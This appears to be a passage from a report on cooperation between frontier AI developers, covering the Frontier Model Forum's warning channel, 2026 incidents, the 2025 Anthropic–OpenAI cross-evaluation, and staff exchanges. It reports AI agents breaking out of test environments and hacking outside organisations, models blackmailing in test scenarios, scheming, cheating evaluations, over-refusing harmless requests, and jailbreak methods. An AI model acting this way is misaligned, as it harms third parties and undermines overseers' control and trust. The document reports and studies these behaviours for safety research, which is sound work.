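All of this comes from the forum itself, which the members support. It hasn't said how many warnings members sent, which members sent them, or how long the fixes took. Its description could fit a channel that carried two warnings a week or two a year. The forum could publish summary figures without revealing secrets, for example that five members had sent 40 warnings and that the median fix took nine days.

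### A common opponent

The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often do this to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It is called "adversarial" when an outsider does it covertly, usually against the developer's terms of use. The main concern in the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is that the copy may acquire the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards.

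In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share information about such attempts, especially by Chinese companies. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* in the Hindustan Times, OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. Two months earlier Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its model's abilities in this way. The companies wanted to detect the attempts, work out who was behind them and block them. They shared only a limited amount because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed.

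Pooling this information would help developers recognize copying campaigns. A customer who asks one developer 50,000 hard mathematics questions might be running a school, but if several developers see the same pattern from linked accounts in the same week, it is more likely to be a copying campaign.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, saw this as the start of wider cooperation. Its *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026) claimed that the Chinese threat had begun "to turn foes into friends". But the companies also had a strong commercial reason to cooperate. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate by US officials, passed on by an unnamed source, that unauthorised distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year. The companies had not shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on such distillation.

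Developers also have a safety reason to stop copying. Chris Meserole, who runs the forum, told a congressional committee in June that criminals can use copied models without worrying about safeguards once someone releases them openly. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he argued that efforts to protect critical infrastructure would fail unless the country also dealt with distillation. Both motives can be genuine, but a careless developer loses as much to copying as a careful one and has the same reason to help stop it, so its help is almost no evidence of how well it tests its own models.

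Having a common opponent may still help indirectly. Staff at rival companies learn whom to call, lawyers get used to approving exchanges, and the companies get some practice using the channel. This would be useful the next time a company had something embarrassing to share. Events in the summer of 2026 tested whether a company would share such information.

### The incidents of 2026

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic used the Frontier Model Forum's channel to warn other members about their 2026 incidents before going public, or that Google or Meta did so about their own problems. The channel is confidential, so they may have used it without outsiders knowing. The forum's *Publications* page listed nothing about the summer's incidents by 10 September, but this is only weak evidence that no warnings were sent, because the forum doesn't publish individual warnings.

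The companies' statements suggest that they learned about the incidents from public announcements. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour by its models. NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* reported that they had broken into three organisations, with the earliest cases dating back to April. Neither Anthropic nor the organisations had noticed. Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement.

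So one company's disclosure led a rival to find and admit its own failures within days, which is what a warning channel is for. But the behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the attack, according to CyberScoop. If OpenAI had recognised it and told the other members then, Anthropic could have started looking by mid-May. That wouldn't have prevented Anthropic's April breaches, but it might have revealed them two months sooner.

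Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, from OpenAI's own technical account, that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. OpenAI may not have kept quiet on purpose, since it could hardly have warned its rivals about something it hadn't understood. One reason to share near misses even when they look minor is that a tester at another company may have seen the same thing and taken it more seriously.

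Once the incident was public, OpenAI was fairly open about it. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* mentions updates on the company's blog and a presentation at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI also gave the research groups METR and Redwood Research enough access to write an independent report. Unlike the forum's channel, public disclosure also reaches developers that aren't members. But a company can't publish a working method of attack before others have had time to fix the problem.

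Outsiders found some of the other incidents. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, discovered that AI agents had tried to hack Canada's national archives on 28 May and 9 June. It told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. Transluce suspected that the agents were OpenAI's but wasn't confident, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

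### What airlines and banks have learned

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane cited airlines as a precedent when he defended the September safety talks between rivals. Airlines learned the need to share safety warnings through disaster. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

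The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before passing on what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

The system has collected well over a million reports, so the protections evidently persuade people to come forward. It is much harder to say how many accidents it has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a problem is. In another programme, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, airlines, manufacturers and regulators study safety data and agree on improvements. The figure people often quote for cooperation in aviation comes from this programme, and it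 is an 83 percent fall in the risk of dying on a US commercial flight between 1998 and 2008. Aircraft and navigation equipment also improved in those years, so sharing can't account for all of the fall.

Banks have shared warnings about cyberattacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center since 1999. Members label each warning to show how widely recipients may share it. When attackers flooded the websites of US banks with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the early victims could tell the others what to expect. This is encouraging but anecdotal evidence that sharing warnings helps.

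Better figures are available for Automated Indicator Sharing, a US government programme that passes technical signs of an attack between companies and agencies in many industries. In mid-2018 only six organisations outside the federal government were sending information, while about 190 were receiving it. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the volume of shared indicators fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. Congress had given participants legal protection in 2015, but that alone evidently isn't enough to keep such a scheme going.

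### Why a company might keep quiet

The 2018 figures look like free-riding. Suppose a member loses 1 unit by sending a warning, mostly in engineers' and lawyers' time, and each recipient gains 3. If all six members of the forum send one warning, each receives five and has a net gain of 14. A member that sends none while the others still do gains 15. If all six reason this way, none sends a warning and none gains anything.

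A small group can deal with free riding more easily than a large one, because five engineers will notice if the sixth never contributes. Punishing the free rider is harder. If the others stopped sending it warnings, its model would stay vulnerable, and attackers could use it to harm people. A milder response would be to show every member how many warnings each has sent, so that executives whose companies had sent none could be asked to explain why.

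Companies also worry about liability. The forum's May brief warns that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear lawsuits, penalties or a loss of competitive position. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies volunteer to the government. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. By mid-September the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, according to an unnamed source cited by Claims Journal.

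Such an exemption would help with antitrust concerns, but it would not spare developers the embarrassment of reporting an incident. Removing a pilot's name from a report to NASA protects her because she is one of hundreds of thousands, but anonymity hardly protects a developer in a group of six. If a member had reported in July that "a developer's agents" had broken into an outside company, the others would have known which developer it was within a week.

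A neutral go-between could reduce the problem. Airlines have used one since 2007. They send flight data to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which combines it so that no airline can see another's records. For AI, a go-between could receive the full account of a near miss, remove whatever would identify the company, and send the other developers only the method and a way to test for it. Waiting until it had two or three similar cases would hide the source better, but would leave the other developers exposed in the meantime. Their trust in the company that came forward also wouldn't rise, because they wouldn't know which one it was.

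## Testing each other's models and doing research together

A company that can test a rival's model itself depends less on what the rival chooses to share, and it may find problems the rival has missed. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. No other pair of frontier developers is known to have done this.

### The 2025 exercise

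The companies did the testing in June and early July and published their reports together on 27 August 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the testing, and a report with nearly the same title (OpenAI, 2025) describes OpenAI's.

| | **Anthropic tests OpenAI's models** | **OpenAI tests Anthropic's models** |
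|---|---|---|
| **Models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **Main subjects** | Help with crimes, flattery, whistleblowing, blackmail, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
| **Access** | Public API, without the models' private reasoning | Public API, with Claude's written reasoning |

An API is an interface through which a program sends prompts straight to a model. The companies used it to study the models themselves, without the extra instructions and filters in products like ChatGPT. Each company also relaxed some of the filters around its models for the other's testers, because those filters would have blocked many dangerous requests before the model could refuse them.

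Newer models have replaced all six. By December 2026, OpenAI's latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra, according to thezvi in *AI #197*, and Anthropic's models included Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to today's models, but they show what one developer can learn by testing another's models.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor. A version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals played users and made up situations for the tested model, working from 250 starting instructions. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. The scores come from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 of 80 turns each.

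Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned", meaning badly at odds with what its developers intended. OpenAI's o3, which reasons in writing before it answers, matched or beat Anthropic's own models on most of these tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse. They gave detailed help with bombs, drugs and terrorist attacks when their standing instructions encouraged it, often after a simple request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear, and in extreme cases the models encouraged users who seemed delusional. But o3 refused harmless requests more often, in about 4 percent of these conversations compared with less than 1 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

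In a separate set of fictional scenarios that gave models a reason to blackmail someone, o3 did so in 9 percent of runs and o4-mini in 1 percent. Anthropic had changed the scenarios for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with those for the other models. In another test, models had to do an ordinary task while secretly doing a harmful one. Anthropic's own models appeared riskier in this test, though Bowman and colleagues thought this was mostly because their software suited Claude better.

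The ranking also depended on which test Anthropic used. When it gave a second auditor open-ended instructions and ran that auditor 50 times on each model, o3 no longer looked better than the Claude models.

### What OpenAI found

Claude did best when a user tried to talk it out of following its standing instructions. When OpenAI hid a password in those instructions and tried to extract it, o3 and both Claude models got perfect scores. On a wider set of conflicts between the instructions and users' requests, Claude slightly outperformed o3.

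For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating it or rephrasing it as a question about the past. The automatic grader rated Claude slightly less resistant than o3 and o4-mini, but OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from grading mistakes. In one case, Claude was asked to help hide a landlord's prejudice against some tenants. It replied with lawful ways to choose tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure.

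Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of questions designed to bring out false statements, and was often wrong when it did answer. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions but also made more things up. On tests of scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims and hides this from people, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. Claude Opus 4 did worse with written reasoning on than off.

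### What the companies learned about themselves

The two companies exchanged results before publishing to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, helped arrange the exercise, but neither company mentions an outside referee checking the findings.

OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests largely confirmed what it already believed: its reasoning models were its safest, and it was already working on the main weaknesses. OpenAI also found some of the more unusual scenarios useful, such as those on whistleblowing. Anthropic said that it had learned about limitations in its models and had improved its own tests. Neither company named a specific serious flaw discovered only because of the other, so the main benefit seems to have been better testing methods.

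The exercise also gave each company some evidence of how its rival behaves. Any customer could test the models on sale, but few could see how Anthropic designed its tests, handled awkward results and how quickly its staff answered questions. A company that had neglected testing would have struggled to do this work in a few weeks. Both companies also reported results that favoured their competitor, which is more convincing than praise for their own models. But neither learned whether the other would delay a launch because of a bad result.

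### What the design could not show

Both companies tested only models already on sale, so the results came too late to affect a release. Bowman and colleagues were less worried about major surprises partly because customers had been using the models for some time. Testing by a rival would be more useful before release, when it could find problems before the public did.

Each company had also developed its tests mainly on its own models. OpenAI's testers found some of their attacks by trying to mislead OpenAI's models and then replayed those conversations to Claude, a method that could miss a weakness only Claude had. Anthropic's testing software was built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6 percent of all conversations. Both companies warned against using the results for precise comparisons.

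Rare behaviour is easy to miss too. In its main comparison of blackmail and similar behaviour, Anthropic based each figure on 100 runs. A test of that size has a 37 percent chance of missing behaviour that occurs in 1 percent of runs. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic itself argued in November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how models behave in practice. Anthropic's long simulated conversations in 2025 partly avoided this problem, but many of OpenAI's jailbreak tests didn't.

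### Has anyone repeated it?

OpenAI and Anthropic had published no results from a second round by December 2026, although they had discussed one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the discussions in September 2026. According to UDN's summary, *Information：OpenAI與Anthropic擬相互壓力測試 找出模型潛在漏洞*, a single unnamed source said that the two companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through the API and promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would again have excluded unreleased models.

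It isn't clear what happened to the deal. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reported that nobody knew whether the companies had completed it before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the talks as continuing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but it relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting. Neither company commented to The Information.

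On 14 September, Elon Musk proposed a much larger exchange, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, his own company and three or four Chinese developers would all test each other's models, according to EFE's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente*. He compared the current system to companies marking their own homework. If nine developers each tested all the others, they would have to arrange 72 tests for every round of releases. Bowman and colleagues found that even one exchange between two companies took substantial work, and they expected such exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. They thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would be easier to expand.

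Lawyers may also advise companies against letting rivals test their models. Musk pointed out that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model despite a rival's warning and the model then caused harm. Ehsan argues that this discourages companies from volunteering, because the first to agree creates a written record of its own known risks. But the same liability would make a rival's warning hard to ignore. A law that required every developer to accept testing would keep this benefit without putting volunteers at a disadvantage.

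OpenAI has since given much deeper access to organisations that don't compete with it. In November 2026 it announced agreements with four independent evaluators, who can see source code and unfinished models where their work requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is probably a better way to inspect a company's secrets than testing by a rival. But a rival has some advantages as a tester, because it has its own frontier models, experienced staff and no commercial reason to be gentle. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that people question both the science of outside evaluation and the field's independence.

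### Access that a rival can withdraw

Frontier developers' terms of service generally forbid customers from using their models to build competing ones. A rival that wants to test a model therefore needs permission, and a commercial dispute can put that permission at risk.

On 1 August 2025, between the testing and the publication of the reports, *WIRED* reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had violated its terms by using its coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that companies throughout the industry evaluate each other's systems to measure progress and improve safety. It called the decision disappointing, because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests.

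The companies had finished testing by the time the dispute became public, though SQ Magazine presented the joint exercise as having happened despite it. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told *TechCrunch* that the exercise and the dispute were unrelated. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, who worked on the exercise, said he wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access.

Both companies' accounts could be true. Suppose OpenAI gives Claude a hundred programming tasks and checks whether the code is secure. This is a safety test, but OpenAI would also learn how good its competitor's product is and where its own needs to improve. Terms of service can't easily separate these uses, since both start with the same prompts.

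A later dispute suggests that a specific contract can help. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, that it planned to stop supplying models to SpaceX's coding tool, formerly called Cursor, because it wasn't confident that SpaceX would follow its terms. In December the companies reached a new agreement with stronger protections for OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. But they had a commercial reason to settle, and safety testing doesn't bring in revenue.

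### How to run a mutual test

The time limits below are suggestions. Lawyers should first clear the project as they would any other joint research.

1. *Scope.* The companies agree on the models, the behaviours they will test and the dates. Each brings its own tests, and both also run a small common set on all the models, including their own. If A's tests make B's model look worse but the common set doesn't, the difference may lie in A's methods.
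2. *Access.* A contract gives named testers permission that overrides the ordinary terms of service and survives a commercial dispute. It says which filters to relax, whether testers can see the model's reasoning and how many prompts they may send. A limit on prompts makes it harder to use the test for distillation. For unreleased models, an independent evaluator is safer, because a rival would learn about the company's plans. OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early versions of GPT-5, for example.
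3. *Trial run.* Engineers at B look at a few dozen of A's conversations with B's model before the main test. In 2025 this might have caught the trouble that OpenAI's models had with Anthropic's tools.
4. *Sealed results.* Each company gives its finished report to a neutral third party before it sees the other's. They can then correct errors, but the third party can tell if they have agreed to soften their criticisms. A university could do this, or perhaps SAFA, which its founders hoped to launch by early 2027 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.
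5. *Right of reply.* The tested company has two weeks to point out mistakes and can publish a response alongside the report. It can't veto a finding. This would have helped with the landlord question, where Anthropic could have shown that Claude's answer was lawful.
6. *Publication.* Both reports come out on a date fixed in advance, whatever they contain. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. The contract should therefore list what a company may remove, and the third party should settle disagreements.
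7. *Dangerous findings.* If A finds that B's model gives useful instructions for a biological weapon, it tells B within a day. A publishes the type of problem but leaves out the prompts and the instructions, as Anthropic did in 2025. B gets 30 days to fix the problem before the report appears. If other models probably have the same weakness, B also warns their developers through the Frontier Model Forum.
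8. *Data.* The testers delete the other company's outputs when they have finished. But if they delete everything immediately, nobody can check a disputed finding, so the third party keeps a sealed copy for a year.

Even a well-run test mainly shows A how B's model behaves. To learn about B's conduct, A has to see how B responds to the results. If A reports that B's model helps with bomb-making in 40 percent of attempts and a retest three months later finds 2 percent, A has good evidence that B fixes problems, whereas an unchanged figure would give A reason to worry that B doesn't. The 2025 exercise had no joint retest, though both companies said their newer models had improved.

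### Papers, test sets and a shared fund

Staff from rival developers also write papers together. In July 2025 about forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Reasoning models often write out their intentions before they act, which gives people a chance to notice a harmful plan. Korbak and colleagues warned that new training methods could take away that chance. They recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when making decisions about training and release.

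A researcher's signature on the paper shows what she believes, but not what her employer will do. The paper's recommendations are more useful because outsiders can check whether developers follow some of them. If developer B's researchers signed the paper and B's next model card doesn't mention monitoring, developer A can ask why.

For *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and similar tricks, and broke most of them in over 90 percent of attempts. People who work together like this learn who is competent and careful. Carlini and his co-author Kai Xiao of OpenAI had both worked on the mutual test a few months before, which suggests that one project can lead to another. But the researchers were attacking other people's defences, so they learned little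 about how one another's companies protect their models.

Outsiders who write papers with developers' staff don't necessarily come to trust the developers. Alan Chan and Sam Manning worked with researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic on a 2026 paper about AI that speeds up its own development. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the two outsiders said safeguards inside the labs had often not been in place.

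Shared test sets make it easier to check a company's claims. If company B publishes its score on a test that company A also has, A can run the test on B's released model. A very different score would suggest that B made a mistake or exaggerated. But B can train its model on a public test until it passes, so AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, keeps about half of its 24,000 prompts private.

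Developers' models can be compared without the developers cooperating. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat to get a high score without doing the task. In 25 scenarios the rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan also developed twelve new safety tests with Nvidia, although Nvidia's own models were among the most likely to cheat and among the worst at resisting hidden malicious instructions. A company gives others more reason to trust it when it helps write tests its own models may fail than when it expects them to pass.

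The AI Safety Fund requires the least contact between developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropic donors in October 2023, and its initial funding was more than $10 million. It pays independent researchers to study AI safety, including ways to test models for dangerous abilities. The research may be useful, but funding it is a poor signal because a rich company can easily afford the donation. A would learn more from whether B gives the researchers access to its models and acts on what they find.

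### Evidence from research joint ventures

Competitors in other industries have done research together for decades. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Determinants of Research Joint Venture Formation* (Hernán, Marín and Siotis, 2003) studied ventures in European programmes. Companies were more likely to join one if they were large or had joined one before. They were also more likely to join if a few firms dominated their industry, if the industry spent heavily on research and if knowledge leaked easily between firms. Frontier AI meets most of these conditions, so it's a little surprising that its developers have done so little formal joint research. Legal worries may be part of the reason.

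Joint research can save money by avoiding duplication. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, estimated that members of SEMATECH, a consortium of US chipmakers, cut their research spending by about 9 percent. But such a saving could harm safety. If A and B each have ten testers and replace them with a joint team of twelve, they save eight salaries but lose a second opinion. The 2025 exercise was useful because the two companies had developed different tests.

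Whether joint research leads companies to do more or less depends on how much of the benefit leaks to rivals. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin showed this in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Two firms sell the same product, and research lowers their costs. If A's research cuts its own cost by $1 per unit, it also cuts B's by β dollars, where β is between 0 and 1. B gains because its own cost falls, but it loses because A becomes a stronger competitor. In their model, the change in B's output is proportional to

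2β − 1.

So B benefits from A's research only if β is more than 1/2. When the firms choose their research budgets together, they take this effect on each other into account, so they spend more than they would separately if β is above 1/2, and less if it is below.

Many safety findings probably have a high β. A filter that stops a jailbreak at B may work almost as well at A, so each company is tempted to let the other pay for developing it. A joint budget would help. A secret way to train models more cheaply has a low β, and companies that planned research on such methods together might do less of it. The economic model covers production costs and ignores accidents, so it supports joint safety research only by analogy.

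Evidence from Japan suggests the same. Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, used patents to measure the results of government-sponsored consortia. Consortia did better when members could learn more from each other and when they worked on basic research. They seemed to do somewhat worse when members competed in the same markets, as frontier developers do.

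Direct competitors also limit what they share. In *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances*, Oxley and Sampson (2004) found that electronics and telecoms equipment makers that competed directly tended to restrict their alliances to research and exclude manufacturing and marketing. The 2025 exercise followed the same pattern, since the companies shared access to products already on sale but not to their unreleased models. These limits make cooperation possible, but they also mean that each company sees only what the other considers safe to show.

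Too many joint projects may also weaken competition. *Collusion through Joint R&D* (Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts, 2014) found signs that US companies that were direct rivals competed less when they belonged to large networks of overlapping ventures. Frontier developers that add a joint fund, a standards body and mutual tests to the Frontier Model Forum would be building such a network, which is a reason to keep each project narrow.

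### When safety research makes models more capable

Some people object that joint safety research may speed up the race it is supposed to make safer. The best example is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind, which were already rivals. They wanted a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and the system learned to predict their choices and then to act on those predictions. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

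OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a language model into ChatGPT, so a joint safety project helped create the products these companies now compete over.

Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that others would soon have developed such a simple method anyway, and that safety researchers needed it before they could work on harder problems. This is plausible, but he was judging his own research, and nobody can check what would have happened without it.

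Another reply is that a shared result gives no company a lead over the others that receive it. That removes one reason to rush, but it doesn't help if all the companies speed up, or if the main worry is how soon anyone builds a dangerous system.

The most practical answer is to choose research subjects carefully. A test that detects hidden sabotage, or a safe way to report a jailbreak, probably does little to make a model more capable. New training methods carry more risk. Having "safety" in a project's title doesn't show which kind of research it is. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that models' scores on many safety tests rise with their general abilities, so a company can appear to make safety progress just by building a stronger model. In the 2025 exercise, the reasoning models generally did best, and OpenAI took this as support for using reasoning to improve both safety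 and capability.

Before starting a project, the companies could ask whether a developer that cared nothing about safety would still want the results. If so, they can narrow the research question, share only the test but not the method, or leave the work to each company. This would sometimes rule out useful research. A careless developer would want a better way to make models follow instructions as much as a careful one would, but such a method might also prevent accidents.

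## Exchanging staff and admitting outside evaluators

A company that tests a rival's model learns how the model behaves, but not what the rival's managers do when their own testers report a bad result. To learn that, it needs someone inside the rival's offices, who could be one of its own employees on loan or an evaluator who works for neither company.

### What a staff exchange would involve

The terms below are suggestions for an exchange in which A and B each send a safety tester to the other. They cover A's tester at B.

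- *Role*: she joins B's testing team and does real work, such as checking whether models already on sale help with hacking. Colleagues explain more to someone who shares their deadlines than to someone who sits and takes notes. She stays away from pricing, launch plans and training methods.
- *Length*: six months to a year, so that she is there for at least one release and for some of the arguments that follow it.
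- *Access*: she can read test results, incident reports and the records of past release decisions. She can't see model weights, training code or future release dates, so she learns about each launch decision only after B has made it public.
- *Supervision*: a manager at B assigns her work, while A goes on paying her. Lawyers for both companies agree in writing on what she may tell A.
- *Return*: she leaves B's laptop and files behind, goes through her notes with a lawyer, and spends her first few months back at A on work that doesn't compete with B's products.

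When company A sends a tester to work at company B, whether the exchange builds trust depends mostly on what she may tell A. If she may say nothing, A gets back a better tester but no evidence about B. The companies could instead agree on a few questions that she will answer when she returns, such as whether B ran every test that its published safety framework requires, whether anyone shortened a test to meet a deadline, and whether a bad result ever changed a decision. She can answer all three without revealing how B builds its models.

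Staff already move between frontier developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, moved there in May 2024. But people who change jobs usually have a reason to prefer the new employer, and what they know about the old one soon goes out of date. A secondment to a government body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is easier to arrange than one to a rival developer because the institute doesn't sell models. It may help officials understand how developers work, but developers don't learn anything about each other from it.

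A more ambitious proposal would put whole teams in the same place. In 2023 the political commentator Petropoulos, writing on the website ConservativeHome, called for "AI Development Sanctuaries", where rival developers would work on both capabilities and safety. He suggested London and wanted guarantees that no single government could take the sites over. He argued that people build trust through small everyday interactions, and that even a marginal increase in trust between AI companies could help slow the race. He offered no evidence that this works for competing companies. His plan would also bring together the engineers who know most about each company's next model, making it very hard to comply with competition law and protect trade secrets. A shared building for safety teams alone would be easier to defend.

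### The chipmakers that lent their engineers

Rival companies have pooled staff on a large scale before. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers, worried about Japanese competition, founded the research consortium SEMATECH in Austin, Texas. Its budget was about $200 million a year, half of it from the US Defense Department. According to Irwin and Klenow, about 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, for between 6 and 30 months.

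SEMATECH's members were willing to lend people to the consortium but much less willing to share what those people knew. *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research* (Grindley, Mowery and Silverman, 1994) describes how the consortium first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but moved towards helping the members' shared equipment suppliers because companies regarded their processes as a competitive advantage. Similarly, AI developers would probably share the tools they use to test models but not the methods they use to train them.

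Some companies gave more than they had to. *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (Browning, Beyer and Shetler, 1995) reports that IBM and AT&T each contributed a manufacturing process of their own. It describes a "moral community" in which people began to contribute to the industry without expecting an immediate return. Advocates of staff exchanges hope for this sort of change, but the evidence comes from a study of a single consortium, and nobody has compared the result with what would have happened without the staff loans.

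American chipmakers regained the largest share of the world market in 1993, though Korean competition and a weak Japanese economy also hurt their Japanese rivals. Two members of the Sematech consortium, LSI Logic and Micron, had left the year before. Sematech's members had a common opponent, and the government paid half the cost. Neither would be true of an exchange in which AI developers check how careful the others are.

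SEMATECH's most useful lesson may be that it put engineers at a neutral site, so no company had to let a competitor into its own factory. AI developers could lend testers to a common laboratory, perhaps under SAFA, the standards body that three of them are planning. That would protect their secrets better than a staff exchange, but while the testers could see how competent their counterparts are, they would not see how other developers make release decisions.

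### Do earlier dealings make companies trust each other?

In *Does Familiarity Breed Trust?* (1995), Ranjay Gulati studied alliances that companies in biopharmaceuticals, new materials and cars formed between 1970 and 1989. Partners in an alliance can sign a simple contract, or they can buy shares in each other or set up a joint company, which costs more but gives each some control if the other misbehaves. Gulati found that companies that had been allied before were more likely to use only a contract. He concluded that they had come to trust each other.

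He inferred this trust from the contracts and didn't measure it. Companies whose first alliance went badly probably didn't form a second, so the repeat partners were partly those that had deserved trust from the start. In *Interorganizational Trust, Governance Choice, and Exchange Performance*, Gulati and Nickerson (2008) looked at 222 arrangements for buying car parts. Companies that already trusted each other tended to use looser arrangements, and their arrangements also worked better. But a carmaker and its supplier both gain when a part fits, while A may gain when B has a setback.

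A staff exchange works through individuals, so it matters whether trust between people becomes trust between companies. Zaheer, McEvily and Perrone (1998) studied both in *Does Trust Matter?*, which covered 107 relationships between buyers and suppliers of electrical equipment. The two kinds of trust tended to go together, but lower conflict and easier negotiations were associated with trust in the other company, and trust between individuals added little directly. If this holds for AI, a visitor needs to come home with reasons to trust the host company that don't depend on the colleagues she met staying there.

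Some evidence also comes from people who move between direct competitors. Wagner and Goossen (2018), in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, followed 42 pharmaceutical companies over 16 years and found that a company that had hired scientists from a competitor was more likely to form a technology alliance with it. The link was weaker if the company already knew the competitor's technology well. Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2010), in *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?*, found that knowledge also flows back to the former employer. Chipmakers that lost employees became more likely to build on the patents of the companies that had hired them, especially when those companies were far away.

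Both results suggest that people keep talking to former colleagues, and that an exchange would add least where companies are close together and already swap employees, as the developers around San Francisco do. The knowledge in these studies was commercially valuable technology, so a company's security staff might read the results as a warning about exchanges.

### What contact does to opinions

Pettigrew and Tropp (2006), in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, pooled 515 studies of contact between groups, with about 250,000 participants. People who had more contact with another group were less prejudiced against it. The average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for roughly 4 percent of the variation in prejudice. The correlation was about −0.29 in programmes designed to give the groups equal status, common goals, cooperation and official support, and about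 −0.20 elsewhere.

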